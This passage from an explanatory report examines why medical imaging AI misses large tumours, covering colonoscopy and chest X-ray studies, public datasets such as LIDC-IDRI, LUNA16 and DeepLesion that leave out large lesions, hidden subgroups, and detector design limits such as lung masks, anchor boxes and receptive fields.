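| Large flat polyps | 19 | 6 |
| Large raised polyps | 31 | 16 |
| All large polyps | 50 | 22 |

The increase seems too large to be due to the software alone. If doctors normally miss about 6% of large polyps, no software could double the number they find. Doctors do miss flat polyps more often, which may explain part of the increase. But 15 of the 28 extra polyps were raised, and Kader and colleagues themselves expect doctors to miss few raised polyps. A likely explanation is that, by chance, more patients with large polyps ended up in the software group.

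Odin Medical, which makes the software, paid for the trial and helped design it, but independent organisations ran it and analysed the data. Nobody compared the software with a version trained on fewer large polyps, so the trial cannot show that the extra examples caused the result. It is still evidence against the idea that polyp detectors in general cannot detect large polyps.

### Models that miss the small details too

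Some AI systems are not good at small details in the first place. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University tested six of these models on 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which showed a single nodule. The nodules averaged 17.3 mm across. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* gives the results, which also show how often each model reported a nodule that wasn't there:

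| Model | Reported a nodule when there was one | Reported a nodule when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| RadVLM | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| MedGemma-4b-it | 5.2% | 0% |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 4.3% |

Even the 27.3% overstates how well LLaVA-Rad detects nodules, because the model reported them slightly more often on X-rays that had none. Only RadVLM and MedGemma were more likely to report a nodule when there was one. The instructions may have contributed to these results, since the researchers asked five of the models for a concise report without mentioning nodules and gave the sixth no instructions.

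Asking models directly about nodules seems to help, but they still miss many. In *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework*, Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) asked five general-purpose models whether they could see nodules in X-rays. The nodules measured 6 to 30 mm, and the models found between 32% and 47% of them. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images, found 74% but also raised false alarms on 31% of the normal X-rays. The researchers chose its cut-off score using the same test images, which probably overstates its accuracy.

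These models do not reliably find bigger abnormalities either. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* reports that GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2, tested on more than 10,000 chest X-rays, all had low sensitivity for a collapsed lung, whatever the size of the collapse. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, sensitivity for fluid around the lung ranged from 21% to 72%.

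These results show general weakness rather than brittleness, because performance was never high enough to fall sharply. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

Software built specifically for chest X-rays does much better. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors from the Japanese company LPIXEL on 1,847 screening X-rays with suspected lung cancer. The detectors found 62.5% to 77.3% of the abnormalities, compared with 59.3% for the doctors who had read the images first.

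For the study, a radiologist rated how easy each abnormality was to see, from very subtle to well visible, which is a closer measure of obviousness than size. All three detectors found fewer abnormalities as visibility declined, with the steepest drop between subtle and very subtle. The 514 well-visible abnormalities could still include a rare kind that the detectors usually missed.

### Misses by task

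Two of the systems below, both for lung imaging, had no large cases in their training examples, and each missed mostly large ones. For most of the other products, the sizes of the cases used in training are unknown, so the table cannot show whether better coverage of large cases explains why the cases they missed were smaller.

| Task and system | Were the missed cases mostly small or large? | Did training cover large cases? |
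|---|---|---|
| Lung CT, Plusman | Mostly small, but with a higher miss rate for masses | Unknown |
| Lung CT, Basel algorithm | Mostly large | No, nothing over 3 cm |
| Chest X-ray, Samsung | Mostly large, among visible cancers | No, no masses |
| Chest X-ray, LPIXEL | Unknown by size, but with a higher miss rate for subtle cases | Unknown |
| Chest X-ray, vision-language models | Unknown | Unknown |
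| Mammography, Lunit | Mostly small, up to 21 mm | Unknown |
| Mammography, Transpara | Mostly smaller than the cancers found, with three of 20 mm | Unknown |
| Brain bleeding, Qure.ai | Mostly small or mild | Unknown |
| Brain bleeding, Aidoc | About half under 5 mm and half from 5 to 18 mm | Unknown |
| Colonoscopy, Odin Medical | Unknown | Yes, over 10% of examples |
| Colonoscopy, other products | Unknown | Probably too few flat and invasive growths |

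## How does the training data leave large cases out?

Large cases can drop out at several points between the hospital and the finished training set. Researchers often collect scans from screening programmes, where large tumours are uncommon. Radiologists then label the nodules, which by definition are no larger than 30 mm. Public datasets keep that limit, and some developers delete very large lesions from datasets that include them. A test set built the same way also has few large cases, so it gives a good average score that doesn't reveal the gap.

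### Screening scans and the 30 mm limit

Screening programmes look for lung cancer in people without symptoms, and most of what they find is small. In the US National Lung Screening Trial, nearly two-thirds of the nodules measured 7 mm or less, according to CTSNet's *Projected Outcomes Using Different Nodule Sizes*. The confirmed cancers in the Basel study averaged 5.0 cm in diameter. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most screening nodules are harmless, but a developer who collects only screening scans will have few tumours as large as those in the Basel study.

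Screening collections vary in the sizes of nodules they contain. *Management of suspicious nodules in lung cancer screening* (2026) compares nodule sizes in eight studies. Nodules under 10 mm predominated in three of them, while nodules of 25 to 40 mm were relatively common in at least two others. Weikert and colleagues note that most earlier tests of lung software used screening scans with nodules of 3 to 30 mm. They cite one exception that included lesions up to 58 mm, but only 12.5% of its 128 lesions were larger than 20 mm.

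The upper limit comes from the definition of a nodule. Armato, Starkey and colleagues (2004) quoted that definition from a radiology glossary in *Toward a Definition of Lung Nodule*, while preparing a public database of chest CT scans for researchers who wanted to develop detectors.

The finished database, LIDC-IDRI, kept the 30 mm limit. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes how seven academic centres chose 1,018 scans, each with no more than about six nodules between 3 and 30 mm. Four radiologists then examined every scan and sorted what they found into nodules of 3 to 30 mm, nodules under 3 mm, and "non-nodules" such as scars.

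This made sense for software meant to find what radiologists overlook, but it left no category for a mass. Scans could still contain masses, because the centres accepted scans that showed other disease. The closest category was "non-nodule". Radiologists marked non-nodules with a single point and no outline, and they did not have to mark every one.

Even among nodules smaller than 30 mm, the larger ones are scarce. *Pulmonary Nodule Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Computed Tomography Images* reports that 95.33% of the nodule images in the database are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. A pixel in these scans is 0.688 mm wide on average, so 32 pixels are about 22 mm. The median nodule image is 12 pixels across, or about 8 mm.

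### How a benchmark inherits the limit

Many research groups have compared their detectors on LUNA16, a public competition that uses 888 of the LIDC-IDRI scans. In *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (2016), Setio, Traverso and colleagues set as targets the 1,186 nodules of 3 mm or more that at least three of the four radiologists had marked. The radiologists had also made 19,004 non-nodule marks in these scans. If a detector marked one of those places, the organisers counted the mark as neither a success nor a false positive.

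If a radiologist recorded a mass as a non-nodule, a detector's score is the same whether it finds the mass or misses it. If no radiologist marked the mass, detecting it counts as a false positive. The best combination of algorithms found over 95% of the target nodules with fewer than one false positive per scan, and it could have done so while missing every mass in the scans.

Training on these scans can do more harm than leaving masses out, because it can teach the network not to mark them. If a developer treats everything except the 1,186 nodules as background, each training step that includes a mass lowers the network's score for that mass.

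One of the programs that supplied candidate locations for LUNA16 was designed to find large solid nodules, those of 10 mm or more. It discarded anything with an estimated diameter outside the range of 8 to 40 mm, so a tumour 7 cm across was too large for it.

None of this reveals what a particular commercial product trained on, because companies can also use scans of their own.

### Lesions that developers delete

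*DeepLesion* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset built from the records of the US National Institutes of Health's hospital, where radiologists had routinely measured lesions for nearly two decades. The researchers extracted 33,688 images with these measurements, from 4,477 patients. The lesions include lung and liver tumours and enlarged lymph nodes. The dataset doesn't come from a screening population and has no 30 mm size limit. In a later version, about 11% of the lesions measured 48 mm or more.

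Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Anchor-Free Lesion Detector on Computed Tomography Scans*, removed that 11% before training their detector. The training portion held 22,901 lesions, so they discarded about 2,500. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *3D Aggregated Faster R-CNN for General Lesion Detection*, did the same for a later detector.

The researchers left out very large lesions because these could easily extend past the edge of the scan block, which then did not show where they ended. Each detector had to predict a lesion's centre and diameter from a block measuring 64 × 128 × 128 mm, and the dataset supplied only 60 mm of depth around each lesion. When the researchers included the very large lesions, the training error fell slowly and oscillated.

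The test set still included the very large lesions, so the results show how detectors handle sizes absent from training. The table gives the share of lesions that each detector found when it made four false positives per image. Both papers used the basic detector as the comparison.

| Detector | Under 10 mm | 10 to 30 mm | Over 30 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic detector | 82% | 88% | 80% |
| 2019 detector | 83% | 87% | 88% |
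| 2020 detector | 83% | 90% | 91% |

All three detectors trained without the very large lesions, but only the basic one did worse on lesions above 30 mm than on those between 10 and 30 mm. Deleting large cases from the training data therefore does not guarantee that a detector will miss them, because its design also matters.

The scoring rule favours large lesions. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within one radius of the lesion's true centre, so it can be off by 30 mm for a 60 mm lesion but only 5 mm for a 10 mm lesion. The group over 30 mm also includes lesions of 30 to 48 mm, which were in the training data. Neither paper includes a successful version of the same detector trained on all sizes, so the effect of deleting the large lesions is unknown.

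### How an average conceals the gap

The overall sensitivity of a detector is a weighted sum over the subgroups in the test set:

sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here w is the share of all true cases that belong to a subgroup, and s is the share of that subgroup that the detector finds. With its detection rates for T1 to T4 tumours, the Basel algorithm would get very different scores on these two test sets:

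- 95% T1, 3% T2, 1% T3 and 1% T4: 0.95 × 0.904 + 0.03 × 0.708 + 0.01 × 0.294 + 0.01 × 0.088 ≈ 88%
- The mix of patients in Basel: 0.259 × 0.904 + 0.331 × 0.708 + 0.159 × 0.294 + 0.250 × 0.088 ≈ 54%, or 172 of 320

On the test set with mostly T1 tumours, finding every T4 tumour would raise the overall score by only 0.9 percentage points. If the set contained 1,000 tumours, random variation in which patients were included would typically change the score by about one point. The developers therefore could not tell from the overall score whether their algorithm found all the T4 tumours or almost none.

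With two published averages, the same formula gives a rough detection rate for the very large lesions in DeepLesion. Zhang and colleagues averaged each detector's sensitivity over seven settings, from one false positive per eight scans to eight per scan. The basic detector averaged 70.8% on the full test set and 73.5% without the very large lesions. If those lesions made up 11% of the test set, the detector found about 49% of them:

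0.735 − (0.735 − 0.708) / 0.11 ≈ 0.49

A difference of less than three points in the average therefore means a gap of about 25 points between very large lesions and all others. The 2020 detector's averages were 77.1% and 77.4%, which implies that it found about 75% of the very large lesions. The 25-point gap and the 75% are estimates, partly because removing lesions from a test set can change which detections count as false positives.

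### Hidden subgroups

Large tumours are one example of a hidden subgroup, a distinct kind of case inside a single label. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues point out that the label "lung cancer" covers solid and hazy tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. A developer who records only "cancer" or "no cancer" cannot check how well the software does on each kind. The researchers measured the problem in three ways and found differences in performance of up to 20%.

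One way to find hidden weaknesses is for a specialist to list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases accordingly. The researchers did this for software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It found 98.1% of the 643 fractures, but its hidden weakness was the subtle ones, of which it found only 90.0%. It handled the obvious ones almost perfectly, finding all of the moderately displaced fractures, in which the broken ends have moved apart, and 99.6% of the severely displaced ones. This method works only for subgroups that the specialist thinks of.

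Another way is to look for a pattern in the software's errors. A radiologist did this for a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, and found that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then compared the network's AUC for patients with and without a drain. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

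| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated patients are in much more danger, and the software was worse at recognising them.

The researchers also used an algorithm that groups cases by the network's internal features, and compared the groups' error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where only 17% of the cases in a group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a group with few. It worked poorly on a set of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in the two groups.

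The bone X-rays also show that software can detect a rare subgroup well. Implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but the network's AUC for them was 0.98, compared with 0.91 for all abnormalities. Metal is easy to recognise on an X-ray. Worn joints were more common, at 43%, but the AUC for them was only 0.76. Their signs are subtle, and the dataset's original labels had marked only 60% of them as abnormal. Large tumours could likewise be easy for software to detect even if they were rare in its training set.

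A follow-up, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether an algorithm can find unlabelled subgroups on which a medical classifier performs poorly. The algorithm divided test images into 15 groups, using features from a general-purpose image model and the classifier's predictions. On chest X-rays, where the classifier looked for enlarged hearts, the algorithm consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were at around 90%. Dividing the same patients by recorded characteristics such as age and sex produced smaller gaps in accuracy.

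The most extreme result came from photographs of skin lesions. One group contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the classifier classified only 5% of them correctly. At most 17 of its roughly 700 errors can be missed cancers, so nearly all were false alarms.

The group may consist largely of lesions that the classifier had called malignant, because the researchers weighted the classifier's predictions heavily when forming the groups. Since malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, such a group would almost automatically have low accuracy. The result is therefore poor evidence that the classifier misses obvious cancers. Dividing the lesions by recorded features such as area and colour did not reveal a comparable gap, so a developer who checked only for an effect of size would not have found this group.

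### Why reweighting needs some examples

Training has the same weakness as testing, because it usually minimises an average error over all examples. If 1% of the training tumours are T4, even failing on all of them adds little to the average error.

Developers can compensate by weighting each tumour by its subgroup's share among the patients the software will serve, divided by that subgroup's share in the training set. Suppose the training set has the mostly T1 mix above, and the software will serve patients like those in Basel. Each T4 tumour then gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, and each T1 tumour a weight of 0.259 / 0.95 ≈ 0.27. The T4 tumours now make up a quarter of the total weight, so a network that misses them all has a high training error.

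Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few examples. A standard measure of how much information a weighted sample holds is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 800, so for estimating an average, the 10,000 weighted tumours are roughly as informative as 800 unweighted ones. Weighting adds no new T4 tumours to the original 100, and anything peculiar about those 100 also counts 25 times. A large network might memorise them.

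Developers can also give more weight to whatever their system gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2020 on LUNA16. After the usual training, they ran the detector on the training scans and then trained it again, concentrating on the regions it got wrong. Average sensitivity rose from 91.0% to 91.7%, though part of this gain may have come from the extra training time. Further rounds could not have taught the detector to find masses, because the competition's targets do not include any.

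Changing the weights on training examples cannot help with a subgroup that has no examples. Two networks could give identical scores for every small tumour, while one finds every large tumour and the other finds none. On a training set of only small tumours, they would have the same error however the examples were weighted. The design of the network and the details of training determine which one a developer gets. This may be why Zhang's detectors differed so much on large lesions after training on the same data.

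Reweighting by subgroup also requires a record of each case's subgroup. For example, developers cannot give more weight to tumours that touch the lung lining if nobody noted the contact, even if the dataset contains many of them.

### A bound on error under distribution shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do when the cases change. For any classifier h from a set H, such as all the functions that a given network can represent:

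error_use(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½ d + λ

- error_train(h) is the classifier's error rate on new cases of the kind it trained on, and error_use(h) is its error rate on the cases it meets in use.
- d measures how different the two kinds of case are. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the training cases and some share of the cases in use. The largest possible gap between these two shares, for any pair in H, is ½ d.
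- λ is the lowest total of the two error rates that any single classifier in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in use than on training cases, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding ½ d to these error rates gives the bound.

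The bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose all the tumours in the training data are small and all those the software is later used on are large. A flexible network can represent two classifiers that agree on every small tumour and disagree on every large one. Then ½ d is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The software may still work on large tumours, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

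A tight bound can be misleading too. Suppose 1% of the cases in use are T4 tumours, which were absent from training, and the other 99% match the training cases. Then ½ d is at most 0.01. If λ is close to zero, the theorem guarantees that the error rate will rise by at most about one percentage point. The software could still miss every T4 tumour, because the bound applies to the average over all cases.

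Developers can estimate d from unlabelled scans, but λ depends on the correct answers for the cases in use. They therefore cannot calculate the bound without labelled masses, which would also let them measure directly how many masses the software misses.

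## Which design choices make large objects hard to detect?

A detector can miss a large tumour even if its training set included many like it. Most lung detectors work in stages, each with its own limits on size or position, and they report a tumour only if it passes every stage.

*Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical detector. The detector won the Data Science Bowl, a competition in which 1,972 teams predicted from CT scans who would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Its designers knew that big nodules are a strong sign of cancer and took several precautions against missing them. Suppose this software receives a scan with a round tumour 80 mm across, growing against the chest wall.

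### The outline of the lung

The software first finds the lungs in the scan to avoid false alarms on the ribs or heart. CT measures how strongly each point absorbs X-rays, using the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1000 and water is 0. Healthy lung is mostly air, so the software keeps regions below −600, turns them into a computed outline called an organ mask, and searches only inside it.

A tumour is solid tissue, about as dense as the chest wall. When it grows against the wall, the two form one bright region, and the edge of the lung mask runs around the inner side of the tumour, leaving the tumour outside. The software then fills everything outside the mask with a uniform grey, so no later stage can detect the tumour.

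Liao and colleagues added two corrections. First, in most slices, the software replaces the outline of each lung with its convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around it. This fills in the dents left by nodules on the wall. The software keeps the original outline in any slice where the hull is more than 1.5 times as large, because low in the chest, where the lung is crescent-shaped, the hull would take in too much other tissue. Second, the software widens the mask by 10 voxels, the small blocks that make up a three-dimensional image.

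A large tumour could trigger this exception. Suppose the lung would normally fill 140 cm² of a slice. The 80 mm tumour takes up about 50 cm² at its widest, leaving a mask of 90 cm². The hull is then 140 / 90 ≈ 1.56 times the mask's area, so the software keeps the dented outline and greys out most of the tumour. A 20 mm nodule in the same place would take up only about 3 cm², and the hull would include it.

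Lung masks often exclude tumours. In *Automatic lung segmentation in routine imaging is primarily a data diversity problem*, Hofmanninger, Prayer and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the tumour lay inside the mask in 318 patients with lung cancer. They compared a tool based on brightness thresholds, an existing neural network (P-HNN), and two versions of the U-net, a common network design, which they trained on ordinary hospital scans.

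| Mask | Median share of tumour inside | Scans with under 5% inside | Scans with over 95% inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold tool | 13% | 113 | 56 |
| P-HNN | 44% | 48 | 78 |
| U-net, 36 training scans | 54% | 46 | 79 |
| U-net, 231 training scans | 69% | 37 | 90 |

The threshold tool left out nearly all of the tumour in 36% of the scans, and even the best mask did so in 12%. The researchers found faulty hand-drawn tumour outlines in 23 scans, which may explain some of these cases. They do not separate the results by tumour size, but *Automatic Segmentation of Anatomical Structures from CT Scans of Thorax for RTP* warns that thresholding may fail on large, dense tumours in particular, and that the usual ways of smoothing the mask's border may not repair it.

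The Dice coefficient, the standard score for a mask, barely reflects this problem because a tumour is usually small compared with a lung. The coefficient is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1. On a mixed set of scans, the threshold tool scored 0.96 and the best U-net scored 0.98.

Hofmanninger and colleagues attribute most of the difference between lung masks to training data. When they trained four network designs on the same scans, the average Dice scores differed by at most 0.02. In many public datasets, the lung outline excludes dense areas such as tumours, so a network trained on them learns to exclude tumours too.

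Software can still find a nodule when the mask is poor. *SIFT-GVF-based lung edge correction method for correcting the lung region* cites an estimate that software loses 5% to 17% of nodules at the masking stage. But the program in *A multiscale Laplacian of Gaussian (LoG) filtering approach to pulmonary nodule detection* (2019) widened its mask and lost only one of 499 solid nodules, which still lay outside the mask. Widening works less well for large tumours, because a 10 mm margin that includes a whole 6 mm nodule would include only the rim of an 80 mm tumour.

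### Boxes of preset sizes

If the tumour is inside the mask, a neural network still has to find it. At each position on a grid, the network in Liao and colleagues' system scores three cubic boxes, with sides of 10, 30 and 60 mm, and estimates how to move and resize each one to fit a nodule.

During training, the software measures how much each box overlaps with a marked nodule, which it also treats as a cube. The overlap is the volume the two cubes share, divided by the volume they cover together. A box with an overlap above 0.5 counts as an example of a nodule, and one below 0.02 as an example of "no nodule". Training ignores the boxes in between.

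For an 80 mm tumour, even perfectly centred boxes overlap too little:

- 60 mm box: 60³ / 80³ ≈ 0.42, so training ignores it.
- 30 mm box: 30³ / 80³ ≈ 0.05, so training ignores it.
- 10 mm box: 10³ / 80³ ≈ 0.002, so it counts as "no nodule".

Under this rule, a tumour over about 76 mm provides no positive examples at its true size, and the small boxes inside it all count as negative. Liao and colleagues also resized the training images at random, by factors of 0.8 to 1.15. This would sometimes bring the 80 mm tumour within the limit, but never one over about 94 mm. Developers can fix this by adding a larger box or by always counting the best-fitting box as positive.

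A large box also helps little if the training set has no large tumours. A 30 mm nodule overlaps with a 60 mm box by at most 30³ / 60³ ≈ 0.13. If no training nodule were larger, the 60 mm box would never get a positive example, and training would only lower its score.

Liao and colleagues anticipated this problem. Nodules in the public LUNA16 scans averaged 8.3 mm, while the competition's scans included many over 40 mm. The researchers therefore marked 754 nodules in the competition's training scans. They also made nodules over 30 mm appear about twice as often in training, and those over 40 mm about six times as often.

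### Patches, a classifier and clean-up rules

A whole full-resolution scan did not fit in the memory of the researchers' graphics processors, so they trained the network on patches, which are blocks of the scan measuring 128 voxels along each side. If each voxel is 1 mm wide, a patch is 128 mm wide and the 80 mm tumour fits in one patch.

In use, the software cuts the scan into larger blocks of 208 voxels, which overlap by 32 voxels. A nodule up to 32 mm across therefore always lies wholly inside at least one block, but the 80 mm tumour may be split between two. If it is centred on the overlap, each block contains only 56 mm of its width. The network may still detect it, but from an incomplete shape with one side cut flat.

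The software then removes boxes that overlap with a higher-scoring one. It passes the five best candidates to a classifier, which estimates the probability of cancer from a patch 96 voxels wide around each. The 80 mm tumour nearly fills this patch, and a tumour over 96 mm would extend beyond it. The classifier uses only the network's output at the centre of the patch, so its estimate depends on how much the surroundings influence that output.

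The classifier receives only the five highest-ranked candidates, so a tumour that ranks sixth never reaches it. Liao and colleagues found that five candidates were enough to include most nodules, but they don't break this result down by nodule size. At least one very large tumour passed every stage, and the system gave that patient a very high probability of cancer.

*EXACT-Net* (2024) reports two misses by a system that used patients' health records to discard marks that did not match the known location of a tumour. In one patient with stage 4 cancer, which had spread through a large area of lymph nodes, the detector missed the tumour and marked a false nodule in the upper right lung. The records let the system remove the false mark but not find the tumour. In another patient, the detector missed a nodule close to the chest wall, partly because its strict settings against false alarms also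 filtered out some true findings.

Adding stages does not necessarily make a system worse at detecting larger nodules. *Tri-Reader* (2026) compares a multi-stage system with the LUNA16-De detector on lung screening scans. The 21 nodules that only the multi-stage system missed had a median diameter of 4.8 mm. The 13 that only LUNA16-De missed averaged 14.6 mm, and the largest measured 35.1 mm.

### A liver system that missed the centres of tumours

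Chlebus, Meine and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network-Based Automatic Liver Tumor Segmentation with Random Forest-Based Candidate Filtering*, report two failures that mainly affected big tumours. Their system outlines liver tumours on CT scans, and it came second in an international competition that year, so it was not a weak system for its time. It works in four steps:

1. Three U-nets process slices of the scan cut in three directions, and a small 3D network combines their results into a liver mask. The researchers trained these networks on 147 scans.
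2. Another U-net labels each voxel in a horizontal slice as tumour or not. The researchers trained it on 101 scans, counting only errors inside the liver or just around it.
3. The software deletes any tumour label outside the liver mask and groups the remaining connected voxels into candidates.
4. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, rejects candidates that look like false alarms. It uses their shape, their brightness and their distance from the edge of the liver. It classified 90% of candidates correctly.

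When a big tumour lay at the edge of the liver, the mask sometimes cut off part of the liver that contained it, so the final outline was incomplete or completely wrong. The software would have deleted the tumour's voxels in the third step even if the U-net had labelled them correctly.

The U-net also had trouble labelling the central voxels of big tumours as tumour. Chlebus and colleagues suspect that the network lacked context. Its receptive field, the area of the input that can influence one output, was 99 voxels wide, or about 79 mm at roughly 0.8 mm per voxel. When this square field is centred on a round 80 mm tumour, the tumour fills about 80% of it, and other tissue appears only in the corners. The brightness of healthy liver varies between scans, so an even grey area can be hard to interpret with so little healthy tissue for comparison.

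The U-nets that outlined the liver had the same design and the same 99-voxel field, but their images had 2 mm voxels, so the field covered 198 mm. Using the scan's full resolution for tumours preserved fine detail, which presumably helped with small tumours, but it made the field less than half as wide.

The choice of training patches may also have contributed. Tumour voxels are much rarer than other voxels, so Chlebus and colleagues trained the tumour network only on patches that contained both kinds. No patch could therefore lie entirely inside a tumour, and the network may have had little training on the interiors of large ones. The researchers do not suggest this explanation, and its importance depends on patch size, which they do not give. Another possibility is that the centres of large tumours look different because the tissue there has died.

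Chlebus and colleagues did not retrain the network with a wider field or different patches, so the cause remains uncertain. They also do not say how many tumours were affected. Their average Dice score, 0.65 on 70 test scans, would not reveal the problem. A system that missed only the central 40 mm of a spherical tumour 80 mm across would miss an eighth of its volume and still score 0.93 on that tumour.

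Missing the core of a tumour is also less serious than missing the whole tumour. A doctor looking at the outline would still notice the tumour, although a volume calculated from that outline would be too small.

### The effective receptive field

Few tumours reach the 79 mm limit, but smaller ones can also be affected. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) show in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the useful part of a receptive field is much smaller than its full width.

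The lung system from the Data Science Bowl and the liver system both use convolutional networks, which combine each pixel with its neighbours at each layer. A simple example is a network that works on a single row of pixels, where each layer adds every value to its two neighbours. After one layer, an output depends equally on three pixels. After two layers, it depends on five, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, because three routes lead to the output from the central pixel and only one from each end. After ten layers, it depends on 21 pixels, and the central pixel has 8,953 routes to the output while each end pixel still has one.

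The weights approach a bell curve as layers are added. For n layers that each combine k neighbouring pixels with equal weight:

full width = n(k − 1) + 1

standard deviation of the influence = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

With k = 3, ten layers have a full width of 21 pixels and a standard deviation of 2.6, while forty layers have a full width of 81 and a standard deviation of 5.2. Quadrupling the number of layers therefore makes the theoretical field almost four times as wide, but only doubles the width of the area with much influence, which Luo and colleagues call the effective receptive field.

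The formula applies to a simplified network, and training changes the weights, so Luo and colleagues also measured the effective field in networks trained on real images. One network, which labelled the pixels of street scenes, had a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. Its effective field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels across during training, but still covered only about 7% of the theoretical area.

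If the liver network's effective field were also 30% of its full width, it would be about 24 mm across. Healthy liver would then have little influence on the network's output at the centre of a tumour only 4 cm wide. This is a rough illustration, because the two networks differ in design and nobody measured the liver network's effective field.

Adding layers is an inefficient way to widen the effective field. Luo and colleagues found that the field grows much faster if the network shrinks the image between layers, as U-nets do, or uses filters that skip some pixels to reach more distant ones. Many deep networks also have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and these make the effective field smaller.

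### Training at one size and testing at others

Clinical studies cannot easily separate the effect of size from other features that come with it, such as contact with the lung lining. Researchers can isolate size by enlarging or shrinking the same pictures, which keeps the shape, label and position the same. They also know exactly which sizes the network trained on.

*Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (Jansson and Lindeberg, 2021) did this with handwritten digits, at sizes from half to eight times the original. It compared an ordinary convolutional network with a scale-channel network, which makes 17 resized copies of the image and runs the same small network on each. The version in the table averages the 17 results. Random guessing would score about 10%.

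| Network | Trained at size | Accuracy at sizes ½ to 1 | Accuracy at sizes 1 to 4 | Accuracy at sizes 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 88.3% | 50.8% | 11.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 | 11.5% | 54.4% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary | 1 to 4 | 88.2% | 99.1% | 74.0% |
| Scale-channel | 1 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| Scale-channel | 4 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 96.6% |

The ordinary network trained at size 1 did little better than guessing on the largest digits. The one trained at size 4 did just as badly on the smallest. Ordinary networks therefore have no general preference for small things. They work best near the sizes they trained on, and in this test accuracy dropped steeply once a digit was more than about 1.4 times larger or smaller. (Some digits above size 4 extend beyond the image, so part of the drop in the last column has a different cause.)

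A small receptive field does not explain these failures. Jansson and Lindeberg made the ordinary network deep enough for its receptive field to cover the large digits, and the same design scored 99.1% at sizes 1 to 4 when trained on that whole range.

After training on sizes 1 to 2, the ordinary network did no better outside that range than networks trained on a single size. This setup is closer to that of a nodule detector, which is trained on a range of sizes and then has to detect a tumour larger than any in that range.

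A network that processes an image at several scales can still fail on large objects, depending on how it combines the results. In another version, the researchers fed the results from three scales into a final layer that learned how to combine them. After training on digits of size 1, this network scored 48.6% on sizes 1 to 4, slightly below the ordinary network. The final layer's weights for large digits had almost no effect on the training error, so training never set them correctly. Averaging the results or taking the highest avoids this problem because both methods treat every scale alike.

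In *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) later extended the approach to harder images, testing it on small pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles. Their networks resize the filters instead of the image. Each filter combines smooth, bell-shaped curves and their slopes, so the network can apply it at several widths with the same learned weights.

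Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) later presented a deeper version in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*. They trained it at one size and tested it at sizes from half to double that. At the training size, it scored 94.3% on clothing, about 92% on small photos of animals and vehicles, and 88% to 90% on larger photos of similar subjects. Its accuracy on clothing stayed almost level across sizes, dropping slightly for the smallest pictures.

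On the larger photos, two of the three versions lost no accuracy when the objects doubled in size, but all three lost up to 9 to 11.5 percentage points when the objects shrank to half size. Shrinking an image destroys detail that enlarging it preserves. With filters of only one starting width, accuracy fell sharply on all three datasets, whether the objects were enlarged or shrunk.

These experiments show that a change of size alone can make an ordinary network fail, and that a different design can prevent this without new training examples. But the networks only had to name the main object in a picture, whereas a detector has to search a whole scan. A large tumour may also differ from a small nodule in more than size, for example by invading the chest wall or blocking an airway. A scale-channel network would probably help with the difference in size but not with these other differences.

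### What larger patches and transformers change

A larger patch lets a network train on a whole large tumour with healthy tissue around it, but the benefit may be small. Sato and Kido (2022), in *Large Batch and Patch Size Training for Medical Image Segmentation*, trained a 3D U-net to outline 15 abdominal structures using patches of four widths, all 64 slices (about 128 mm) deep.

| Patch width | Approximate width in mm | Dice score |
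|---|---|---|
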